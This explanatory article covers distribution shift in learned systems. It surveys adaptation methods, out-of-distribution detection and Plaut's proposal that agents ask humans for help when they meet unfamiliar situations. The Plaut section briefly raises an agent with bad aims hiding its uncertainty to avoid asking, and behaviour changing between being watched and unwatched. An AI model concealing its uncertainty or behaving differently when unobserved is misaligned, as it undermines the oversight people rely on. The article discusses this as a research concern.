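# How learned systems adapt to new situations and when they hand control to people

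## What is distribution shift, and why would a machine hand over control?

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers collect a large set of examples, called the training data, and adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit them. Spam filters, programs that read X-rays, driverless cars and chatbots are all made this way. The method relies on the assumption that the situations the system meets in use will resemble those in its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the two, and an input unlike those in the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

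Some shift is unavoidable because the world changes after the training data are collected. The shift is often harmless, but sometimes it leads a system to give wrong answers with no outward sign of trouble. Where a wrong answer can injure someone, engineers may prefer that the machine yield, which means handing a single decision, or control as a whole, to a human operator. For example, a program that reads scans can pass a difficult image to a radiologist, and a car can return control to its driver. Both depend on the machine yielding at the right moments and on someone being there to take over.

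### Three forms of shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for the right answer, or label. The training data follow a joint distribution $p(x, y)$, which gives the frequency of each pairing of input and answer. It splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer given the input. The standard forms of shift, summarized in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

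In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cars from pictures taken on sunny days and is then given pictures taken in rain and snow, though what counts as a car has not changed.

In label shift, the frequency of the answers, $p(y)$, changes, but each answer still produces the same kind of input. Diseases and symptoms are the usual example. Suppose 90% of people with some infection cough, and 10% of people without it do. When one person in a hundred is infected, someone with a cough has about an 8% chance of having the infection. In an epidemic, when one in ten is infected, that chance rises to 50%. The infection causes the same symptoms as before, but a program trained before the epidemic will underestimate the chance that someone with a cough is infected.

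Concept drift, also called concept shift, is a change in $p(y \mid x)$ while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States. A translation program that learned them in one region will get them wrong elsewhere. In the epidemic, the odds that someone with a cough had the disease also changed, but only because the base rate did, so anyone who knows the new base rate can recompute them. Under concept drift, knowing the new base rate is not enough to recompute $p(y \mid x)$.

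Real cases mix these forms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a hospital robot that switches from working with staff to working with patients, which changes both what it senses and what its observations mean. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for many common tasks. The terms are also used inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of an entirely new class as label shift, but the textbook's method for correcting label shift works only if no new class arrives.

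The distinction still matters because it affects what a system can detect. Covariate shift shows up in the inputs, but concept drift may not, and detecting it typically requires labelled data, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026). Somebody therefore has to supply the right answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the photographs stay the same. The change can't be detected from the photographs alone, and without some assumption about how the new situation relates to the old, learning a reliable classifier is impossible.

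A visible shift may be harmless. *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems* (Weimer, 2019) gives a toy example of a detector for faulty accelerometer readings. In training, normal readings score around 0.5 and faulty ones around 2, so the detector flags anything above 1. If faulty readings later rise to between 2.4 and 2.6, the inputs have shifted but the detector is still right every time. If they fall to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, it misses two of the three. An alarm that detects only changes in the inputs could go off in both cases.

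### Gradual drift and situations new in kind

Shifts also differ in pace. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives examples from fraud detection. New tactics appear overnight after a policy change, fraudsters adjust their methods over months, and certain patterns return every Black Friday. Slow drift is easier to handle. When a traffic camera's lens degrades a little each month, last month's parameters are nearly right, and a little further training on new images may be enough.

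A new kind of situation poses a different problem. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses a separate term, concept evolution, for the appearance of new classes. Hodge and colleagues imagine a traffic-sign reader, built for the European market, that encounters a Chinese sign. The right answer may not be among the answers it can give. This problem doesn't depend on how fast conditions change. Nightfall changes a camera's pictures within an hour but may bring no new kind of object, while a new kind of vehicle can spread through a city over years.

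An input that looks very strange to a person can be easier for a system to handle than one that looks almost familiar. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) distinguishes inputs far from the training data, which a system can easily reject, from inputs near the edge of that data, which it easily confuses with familiar ones. A classifier of cats and dogs is likely to have more trouble with a fox than with a house.

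### Uncertainty, calibration and prior knowledge

To hand over control at the right moments, a system needs some estimate of its own uncertainty. Textbooks distinguish two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, as in a coin flip. Repeated ruler measurements of a table also differ slightly, because the markings never line up perfectly with the edge, and taking more measurements doesn't make each one less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat, which fails on many cats and would improve with more pictures of them.

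Epistemic uncertainty is the natural reason to ask a person, who may know what the system does not. No one can tell the system how a coin will land, but a person may still be the right one to decide whether to bet on it.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success. For every confidence level $\alpha$, a calibrated system satisfies

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = \alpha) = \alpha$$

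so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is a property of a whole set of answers, never of one. It is also less than it sounds. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration, and its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to hand over.

Confidence estimates become less reliable under distribution shift. In a 2019 experiment that Valdenegro-Toro reproduces, Ovadia and colleagues corrupted test data at five levels of severity and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. As the corruption grew, accuracy fell and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. In a later example from the same notes, Claude, Anthropic's language model, was shown a progressively blurred photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Its answers ranged from Japan to Lake Como in Italy, while its stated confidence stayed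 between 60% and 90% and was no help in telling which answers were right. So a system that asks for help whenever its confidence drops is relying on a measure that tends to fail in the conditions it is meant to detect.

The remaining ingredient is prior knowledge, meaning whatever the system brings to a new situation, such as training data, a simulator, a physical model, or built-in assumptions about what stays the same. A little prior knowledge can be enough to rule out a dangerous option without trying it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

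### The coffee robot

Prior knowledge does not always cover a new situation. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a robot that learned to make coffee on worktops that held only mugs and ingredients. In use, it finds a vase on the worktop. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or of no consequence, and the training data are compatible with all three.

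This is a logical problem that more computing power cannot solve. Suppose one scoring rule for the robot's behaviour penalises broken vases, another rewards them and a third ignores them. All three give identical scores on any scene without a vase. Because no training scene contained a vase, the robot cannot use the training data to choose between the rules and needs information from another source.

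A robot built on a language model would probably do better, because people have written plenty about broken vases. This prior knowledge would leave fewer open questions, but the robot still wouldn't know whether this owner was about to throw this vase away.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed "distributional shift" among five practical problems. It proposed that a system in unfamiliar conditions should often perform well and should recognise when it is performing badly. Amodei and colleagues had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. In their fictional example, a cleaning robot that had never seen a pet tried to wash one with soap. They considered it mostly unexplored how a system should respond once it detects an unfamiliar situation. Asking people was the natural idea, but it may be unclear what to ask, and in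 an emergency there may be no time.

In the same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues approached the problem through the training data in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They retell a story about a US Army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to judge brightness. The coffee robot has the same problem, with a vase instead of the weather. The online textbook has a different version, in which the network tells tanks from empty forest by shadows, so the story is best read as a parable, as Taylor and colleagues call it. They wanted a classifier that could recognise that its data contained no Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask its user. They called this inductive ambiguity identification,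 a term from an earlier agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), and added that the system should query its user only when necessary.

### Four responses

A system in the robot's position has four courses open to it.

- It can carry on. This is what happens by default if nothing marks the vase as unusual, and it is also correct for the many shifts that do not matter.
- It can adapt, changing its behaviour or parameters to suit the new conditions. That works where the conditions themselves supply the missing information. A robot can learn how slippery a floor is by moving slowly across it. It cannot learn the owner's feelings about the vase that way, short of breaking it.
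- It can ask a person about the vase, or yield control altogether.
- It can fall back on a simple behaviour thought to be safe, such as keeping its arm still, either until somebody answers or because nobody will.

Fallback behavior is hard to design because stopping can itself be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, and a robotaxi that halts in traffic poses the same problem. Hodge and colleagues add that engineers need to plan for these responses early, since routing decisions to people in real time affects the architecture of the whole system.

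These responses are part of a loop in which the system detects a change, chooses a response and carries it out. Each step can fail separately. The robot may fail to detect the vase, detect it but continue anyway, or request help and get no reply. When someone does reply, developers can use the reply as training data so that the next vase is no longer new to the system.

### Plaut's case for asking, and its limits

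Plaut argues for asking, with a fallback to cover the wait, and gets there by eliminating the alternatives.

Plaut grants that broader training helps, but eliminating distribution shift would require training data that covers every situation the system will ever meet. That looks impossible in an open environment, where situations keep arising that did not exist during training.

Designers could accept shift and aim for a system that always generalises correctly, meaning that it applies what it has learned to new cases in the right way. Learned systems often do this, so the aim has some basis. But Plaut uses the coffee robot to argue that when the data leave a real ambiguity, a system can only guess correctly by luck.

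People could instead supervise constantly and catch each error before it does harm. This provides information the machine lacks, but it becomes impractical as the number of machines grows, and even one person per machine may be too slow to check every action. A second AI system could keep up, but it would also be a learned system and could fail in unfamiliar situations too.

Plaut therefore proposes that the agent (the AI system that acts) ask for supervision when it needs it. The agent learns to recognise when it is uncertain or out of distribution, asks for help, and acts cautiously until help arrives. One person might then supervise many agents.

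Plaut's argument by elimination works better against each alternative on its own than against a combination. Plaut objects only that none of the alternatives solves the problem, so developers can still broaden the training, spot-check some actions and let the system ask as well. A bigger weakness of the proposal is that it relies on the machine to notice when something is unfamiliar. A robot that does not recognize the vase as unusual never asks about it, whereas constant supervision, though expensive, does not depend on the machine's estimate of its own competence.

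Plaut considers two further objections. The first is that requests may overwhelm the supervisors once there are enough agents. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work unless people can at least partly supervise them, but expects commercial pressure to override this, and so also studies caution without help. The second objection is that an agent with bad aims would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut concedes that this is likely, and offers the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent later. The training should produce an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and so has a reason to ask. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, are directly relevant to whether training can do this reliably.

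Another premise is that distribution shift causes many safety failures. Plaut argues that a system presumably behaved well in training, or nobody would have deployed it, so bad behaviour in use probably comes from some difference between the two. Many cases fit, such as the 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues, which Plaut cites, that networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. But Plaut also counts malicious prompts as shift, and even the change from being watched to being unwatched. A definition that broad covers a great many failures that testing missed, which makes the premise more likely to be true but less informative.

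Plaut names some failures that distribution shift does not explain. Some faults appear during training, but developers miss them because they are rare, or notice them and judge them acceptable. Several agents can cause harm together even if each behaves safely alone. Privacy problems also seem largely unrelated to distribution shift. A machine that asked for help in every unfamiliar situation would still repeat any mistakes its developers had overlooked in familiar ones.

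## When can a system adapt to new conditions by itself?

A system that adapts without help can draw on what it learned before deployment and on what its sensors pick up afterwards. These new readings usually aren't labeled with the right answers, so to learn from them, the system must make a correct assumption about what has stayed the same. Adaptation methods differ mainly in which assumption they make.

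### Reweighting the training data

Importance weighting is the textbook method for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input does not. Suppose that 90% of the images used to train a car's vision system show dry roads and 10% show wet ones. The system errs on 2% of dry images and 12% of wet ones, so its average error is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$$

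The car then moves to a rainy region, where 30% of the driving is on dry roads and 70% on wet ones. The system is the same as before, but its average error is now

$$0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 12\% = 9\%$$

Developers can work this out without labelling a single new image. They give each training image a weight, which is the frequency of its kind in use divided by its frequency in training:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

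Dry images get a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and wet images get 0.7/0.1 = 7. The weighted average of the training errors is then 9%, the same as the error in the new region. Developers can also retrain the system with these weights, so that a mistake on a wet road counts 21 times as much as a mistake on a dry one. The retrained system will probably lose a little accuracy on dry roads and gain more on wet ones.

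This weighting makes the estimate noisier. By a standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, 1,000 training images with these weights are equivalent to only about 200 equally weighted ones, because the 100 wet images now carry most of the total weight.

Suppose instead that 30% of the driving is on dry roads, 50% on wet roads and 20% on snow, which appears in no training image. The weight for snow would be 0.2 divided by zero, which is undefined. Dry and wet roads contribute 6.6 percentage points of error, and snow could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points. The average error therefore lies between 6.6% and 26.6%, and the method cannot narrow that range. A single snowy picture among a million training images would give snow a defined weight of 200,000, but everything the system learned about snow would then depend on that one picture.

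### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could do better by studying the new inputs closely. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this cannot work in general. Their learner receives labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled examples from the new ones, and has to produce a classifier for the new conditions. They considered three assumptions that might make this possible:

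- The right answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift).
- The old and new inputs are similar. More exactly, any two classifiers available to the learner disagree about equally often on both.
- At least one available classifier does well in both conditions.

Earlier work had shown that a system can adapt to new conditions if the inputs stay similar and a single classifier works well in both the old and new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues showed that meeting only one of these requirements is not enough, even under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

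The proof constructs two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart. In both, the possible inputs are numbered points along a line. Every training example falls on an odd point and has the label 0, while every input after deployment falls on an even point. The points lie so close together that the two sets of inputs look nearly identical. In one world the even points also have the label 0, and in the other they have the label 1. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point occurs in both sets, so no point changes its label. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Whatever it answers on the even points, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more.

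Ben-David and colleagues also showed that importance weighting can backfire. Suppose that training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" everywhere else. The learner must pick a threshold, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, which gets only the inputs above 0.9 wrong. In use, all inputs fall above 0.9.

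If the right answer there is still "yes", the original classifier is always wrong, and reweighting removes all the errors by moving the threshold to 1. If the right answer there has changed to "no", the original classifier is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but the learner can't detect this from its data.

These are worst-case results, and Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice. The alternating points are contrived, and assuming that neighbouring inputs usually have the same label rules them out. But that assumption is prior knowledge that someone has to supply.

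One popular approach trains a network to find features that look the same in old and new conditions. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample in which such a network does well on the training data but fails in use. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where unlabelled inputs provably help. The problem changes when the system has labelled examples from the new conditions, which an operator might provide. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* shows how to balance these examples against the old data.

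### Adapting a small part of the system

Machines that move can measure some of their own mistakes, which gives them an advantage over image classifiers. When wind pushes a drone off course, the drone can measure how far it has drifted. That measurement serves as a kind of label, and the drone gets a new one many times a second. The remaining difficulty is learning from these labels fast enough to avoid a crash.

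O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, solved this by leaving very little to learn in flight. They first flew a drone for two minutes in each of six steady winds, 12 minutes in all, and trained a neural network on the recordings. The network learned a set of patterns, written $\phi(x)$, that describe how air pushes on the drone given its speed, tilt and motor commands. A second network tried to guess the wind from these patterns, and the training penalised patterns that made guessing possible. This forced everything specific to a particular wind into a short list of coefficients $a$. The estimated force of the air is then

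$$\hat{f} = \phi(x)\,a$$

During flight, the controller keeps the patterns fixed and updates only the coefficients, using the drone's position error and the gap between the predicted and measured force. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds on a computer the size of a credit card.

The team compared this with several conventional controllers, including INDI, which estimates the force of the air directly and uses no learned patterns. The drone flew a figure of eight, and the table gives its average distance from the intended path. Wind speeds in training went up to 6.1 m/s.

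| Wind speed | Neural-Fly | INDI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 2.9 cm | 6.3 cm |
| 4.2 m/s | 3.7 cm | 5.9 cm |
| 8.5 m/s | 5.3 cm | 8.2 cm |
| 12.1 m/s | 8.7 cm | 10.1 cm |

Neural-Fly kept its lead at twice the strongest training wind, but the lead shrank from 54% in still air to 14%. The method relies on every wind being a different mixture of the same patterns, which seems roughly true of stronger winds. If a disturbance is not such a mixture, no choice of coefficients can fully correct for it.

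Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, short for Rapid Motor Adaptation, got their prior knowledge from a simulator. They wanted a four-legged robot to adjust to slippery ground or a heavy load within a fraction of a second, since a robot that needs minutes of practice will fall over while practising. The training had two stages:

1. In simulation, a controller learned to walk by trial and error while receiving information that a real robot lacks, such as the friction of the ground, the weight of the load and the strength of each motor. An encoder compressed these 17 numbers into eight.
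2. A second network, the adaptation module, learned to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. The simulator supplied the right answers.

On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the controller acts on the latest one. The parameters of both networks stay fixed, so all the adaptation comes from the changing estimate. When the robot's feet began to slip on an oily plastic sheet, the estimate changed and the robot recovered its gait. It crossed the sheet in 90% of runs.

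In simulated tests with conditions slightly beyond the training range, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the module, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% when it was given the true conditions. The module therefore provided nearly all the benefit of knowing the conditions, but the robot still failed almost a quarter of the trials even when it was given them.

Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover the situations the robot will meet, though their own robot managed slightly more than that. It had never encountered stairs, yet it got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, probably because a step felt through the legs resembles the rough ground in the simulator. The robot had no camera, and it sometimes fell when the ground dropped suddenly or several legs were blocked at once.

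Newer robots use the same approach with better components. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys them. One of these systems, SplitAdapter, addresses a weakness of modules like Kumar's, which combine the effect of a load and the quirks of the robot's own body in a single estimate. SplitAdapter estimates the two separately. With an unfamiliar 6 kg load, it completed 93.3% of full lifting-and-carrying tasks, compared with 60% for a single-estimate version.

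A controller trained in one simulator can also learn false assumptions, because each simulator simplifies physics in its own way. PolySim trains a controller in several simulators at once. Compared with training in one, this raised the controller's success in moving between simulators by 52.8%.

TTT-Parkour goes further by extending the prior knowledge on the spot. The robot scans unfamiliar terrain with a depth camera, software builds a simulated copy, and the controller trains in it before the robot tries the real terrain. This takes less than ten minutes and let the robot succeed on wedges, stakes and narrow beams where it had failed before. The method comes closest to solving the snow problem because the robot collects the missing data itself. But the robot needs time to stop, and the simulator must get the new physics right. A scan records the shape of a surface but may not show how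 slippery it is.

### Learning from the system's own confidence

An image classifier has no position error to measure. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the classifier's own confidence instead. Their measure is the entropy of a prediction,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$. Entropy is high when the classifier spreads its bets. A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% cat and 10% dog has 0.33.

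For each batch of new images, Tent first recomputes the average and spread of the signals inside the network. It then adjusts the settings that scale and shift those signals, less than 1% of all parameters, to lower the average entropy of the network's predictions. Because the whole batch shares these settings, Tent cannot simply make the prediction for each image certain separately.

Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that confident predictions are right more often than less confident ones, and that corrupting an image tends to raise entropy. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and snow, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the averages and spreads alone and 47.4% for the best method that relied on special training.

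Tent fails when the classifier starts out mostly wrong. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a classifier from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, error fell from 18.2% to 8.2%. In the opposite direction, error started at 71.3% and rose to 79.8%. When most answers are wrong, making them more confident mostly strengthens mistakes. The next update then starts from a worse classifier, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that errors can accumulate in this way. The system also has no internal sign of trouble, because Tent is designed to lower entropy, so lower entropy is no evidence that the answers have improved.

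Researchers have proposed many ways to make adaptation more reliable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA, which learns only from images whose predictions have entropy below a threshold, because learning from uncertain predictions can do harm. SAR looks for parameter values where small changes have little effect on entropy. AETTA estimates the classifier's accuracy by switching off random parts of the network and checking whether its predictions change.

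These repairs probably make adaptation safer, but a filter based on entropy doesn't catch confident mistakes, and distribution shift produces many of them. Recent robot systems that Nguyen and colleagues cover avoid this problem by adapting to feedback from the environment, which can reveal errors even when the system is confident.

### Planning for a change that the system can measure

A vehicle in traffic has to predict what other vehicles will do, and their behavior varies by place and time of day. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, assume that some measurable quantity, such as traffic density, tracks these differences. They call this quantity a nuisance parameter.

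The planner uses conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. For example, the method might sort the errors from 99 past cases by size. If the next case comes from the same conditions, there is at least a 90% probability that its error will be no larger than the 90th smallest. The planner draws a circle of that radius around each vehicle's predicted position and keeps its own path outside the circles. After conditions change, the old errors are no longer representative, and the circles may be too small.

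Rahaman and colleagues therefore train a diffusion model, the type of generative model behind many image generators, to produce typical prediction errors for any value of the nuisance parameter. In use, the vehicle measures the parameter, generates several hundred synthetic errors, and takes the radius $C$ from those. It then adds a margin for the generator's own inaccuracy:

$$C^{\text{rob}} = C + \Delta(r)$$

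Here $r$ is a bound on the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving vehicles. Ten environments differed in how far those vehicles moved sideways, and the nuisance parameter was their average sideways speed during a short observation period. The generator trained on every second environment, which left five unseen. They compared four planners: one with fixed old data, one with synthetic data and no extra margin, and two with synthetic data and margins calculated in different ways.

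When the vehicle planned once and never updated its plan, the planner with old data frequently violated the safety distance. The planner with synthetic data but no margin also violated it. Both planners with margins had near-perfect safety, and their circles contained the other vehicles at the target rate of 90% in all ten environments. Constant replanning also reduced collisions for the weaker planners, even where their circles were too small, so replanning can provide some of the benefit of good prediction.

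The guarantee holds only if $r$ is large enough, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know $r$ without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data collected in the new conditions or, if there are none, from pooled data from the most similar known conditions. Pooling is reasonable for interpolation, and four of the five unseen environments lay between two that the generator had trained on. It offers little protection against a change that the nuisance parameter does not capture, such as drivers who brake harder but steer as before.

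Planning may also be too slow. It took 42 milliseconds per step without synthetic data and up to half a second with it. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but each of the simulated vehicle's steps lasts only an eighth of a second.

### Recognising a change without knowing the remedy

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested how much it helps a system to notice that conditions have changed. The test used a simulated two-legged walker whose controller works from camera images. The controller scored around 975 in a mild variation with extra joint damping, but only about 26 when Zhao made the walker's torso three or five times heavier.

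A simple detector separated normal from changed conditions almost perfectly. But detecting a change is not enough to determine which joint the controller should move differently, or by how much. Penalising risky plans did not help, because the planner had no better plan to switch to.

Zhao's solution leaves the original controller untouched and trains a small "expert" network for each known type of change. The expert adds a correction to the controller's action:

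$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t^{(c)}$$

where $c$ is the type of change. If conditions look normal, the correction is zero. Each expert learned from pairs of actions, one from a stretch of walking that went well and one from a stretch that went badly. Over 30 paired runs per condition, the experts raised the score by between 5.25 and 8.08 points. The gains are statistically solid and very small, since the walker went from about 26 to somewhere in the low thirties. It still could not walk properly.

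An expert trained for weakened motors lowered the score under that condition by 17 points compared with using no expert, although this result was only marginally significant. The original controller's performance had varied a lot with weakened motors, so the training pairs probably reflected luck more than skill. The expert had seemed to do well in training, picking the better action 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the experts that worked.

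The system also could not tell new types of change from known ones. Eight methods did little better than chance, so a person had to define the types in advance.

The first half of Zhao's title should be read with caution. When Zhao reduced friction or doubled the damping, the controller still scored above 930, and the system classed about 99% of the situations as normal. The system may mostly have been recognising when the walker was already failing. The evidence for the second half comes from only two simulated bodies. Neural-Fly and RMA adapted well to changes that their training had prepared them for, but Zhao's experts had the much harder task of learning a new way to walk from recordings of a controller that could barely stand.

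### Forgetting, and failing to stop

Zhao's experiments also show that adapting a controller to new conditions can make it worse in normal ones, which is why the original controller was worth protecting. Retraining it directly on the heavier torso lowered its score in normal conditions by 20 points in one set of runs and 50 in another. A single correction network that applied everywhere lowered it by 410. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store old and new skills, so training on the new conditions overwrites what the system had learned about the old ones. A car that adapted to a week of snow this way could drive worse on dry roads afterwards.

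The usual remedy for forgetting is to freeze the main network and put new knowledge in small added modules, which engineers can remove if they perform poorly. Nguyen and colleagues report that in MOSAIC, a system for humanoid robots, such a module worked better than retraining the base network. Separate modules don't eliminate forgetting, however. SkillsCrafter, which stores each new skill in its own module, still had 16.0% forgetting across 18 skills, compared with 20.8% for the best competing method. Some forgetting is useful. For example, a robot with a new arm should discard the old arm's calibration.

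A system can also keep adapting when it should have stopped. Nguyen and colleagues note that neither broad training nor online adjustment specifies when adaptation should begin, and neither specifies when it should end. SuperStAR, a method that Lin, Jang and colleagues (2024) present in *DC4L*, is unusual in having explicit rules for stopping. It leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a series of corrections to the images, such as contrast adjustments, that should not change what they show. After each correction, it measures how far the batch still is from a set of clean images. The method improved average accuracy on ImageNet-C by up to 14.21%.

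Corrections can make images look more like the training data without making the classifier more accurate. For example, if the batch contains a new kind of animal, adjusting the contrast will not produce a right answer. SuperStAR therefore checks before each correction whether the batch is "operable", meaning that a smaller distance from the clean images goes with higher accuracy. Because it cannot measure accuracy without labels, it uses a small classifier, trained beforehand on artificial corruptions, to predict whether the batch is operable from the images' brightness, contrast and entropy. The method also stops when the distance has fallen far enough or when the latest correction barely reduced it.

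That check is itself a learned system, and an unfamiliar kind of corruption could mislead it. SuperStAR stops only the corrections. The classifier still labels the images, because the algorithm has no step for declining to answer or calling in a person.

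## How can a system tell that a situation is new to it?

A system needs some sign that it can't handle a situation reliably before it can decline to answer or call in a person. Engineers usually have it compute a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

A detector's score could measure how unusual the input is, how likely the system's answer is to be wrong, or how dangerous the outcome could be. Any of these can be high while the others are low. A hot-air balloon above the road is unusual, but a car can correctly ignore it. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is common, but the car may well mispredict whether the person will step out, and that mistake could be fatal. A photo app that confuses two breeds of terrier is often wrong but does no harm. Operators mainly want to know about danger, but most detectors measure how unusual the input is or how doubtful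 the answer is, because those are easier to compute.

### Four ways to score an input

The simplest score is the classifier's highest output probability:

$$s(x) = \max_c \, p(y = c \mid x)$$

A system can flag an input as new when the highest probability its classifier gives to any label is low. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives a fox 55% cat and 45% dog, the score is only 0.55. This score measures doubt between the labels the classifier knows, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such doubt is different from novelty. Many familiar photographs show several objects, which makes the right label unclear and can lower the score. A new kind of object may still score high if it happens to have the features that the classifier uses to recognise one of its classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet,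 a large collection of labelled photographs, and set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With scores based on the networks' outputs, more than 60% of the new images also passed.

Another score is the distance from the training data. Just before its final layer, a network has turned each image into a list of numbers called features, written $e(x)$. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the centre $\mu_c$ of the nearest class, relative to the normal spread $\Sigma$ of the data:

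$$d(x) = \min_c \,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

A distance score comes closer to measuring unusualness, but only in the features that the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features fell among those of the cats. Detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a random new input scores as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and the distance score reached 53.7%.

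Ensembles use disagreement instead. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their predictions. The entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction $\bar{p}$ then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \overline{H(p_m)} + \text{disagreement}$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ and the bar stands for an average. If two networks both say 50% cat and 50% dog, the total is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one is 99% sure of cat and the other 99% sure of dog, the total is again 0.69, but disagreement accounts for 0.64 of it. The disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Experiments in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) supported using epistemic uncertainty for this purpose. It rose considerably on images far from the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty did not.

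Li and colleagues object that more training data makes the networks agree, even though new kinds of input still exist. They found that detection got worse as the training set grew. However, their experiment varied only the last layer of a network, and networks that differ throughout may keep disagreeing about strange inputs for longer.

An ensemble also multiplies the computing cost. Evidential networks aim for a similar estimate from a single network, which learns to output its prediction together with the strength of the evidence for it. In the version that Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use on robots, the network outputs a prediction $m$ and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its epistemic uncertainty is

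$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

Here $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ is the expected noise, and $\nu$ acts like a count of the observations behind the prediction. If the noise is 2, the uncertainty is 2 when $\nu$ is 1 and 0.1 when $\nu$ is 20. But $\nu$ is a learned output of the network, not an actual count, and it may be wrong for an input unlike the training data.

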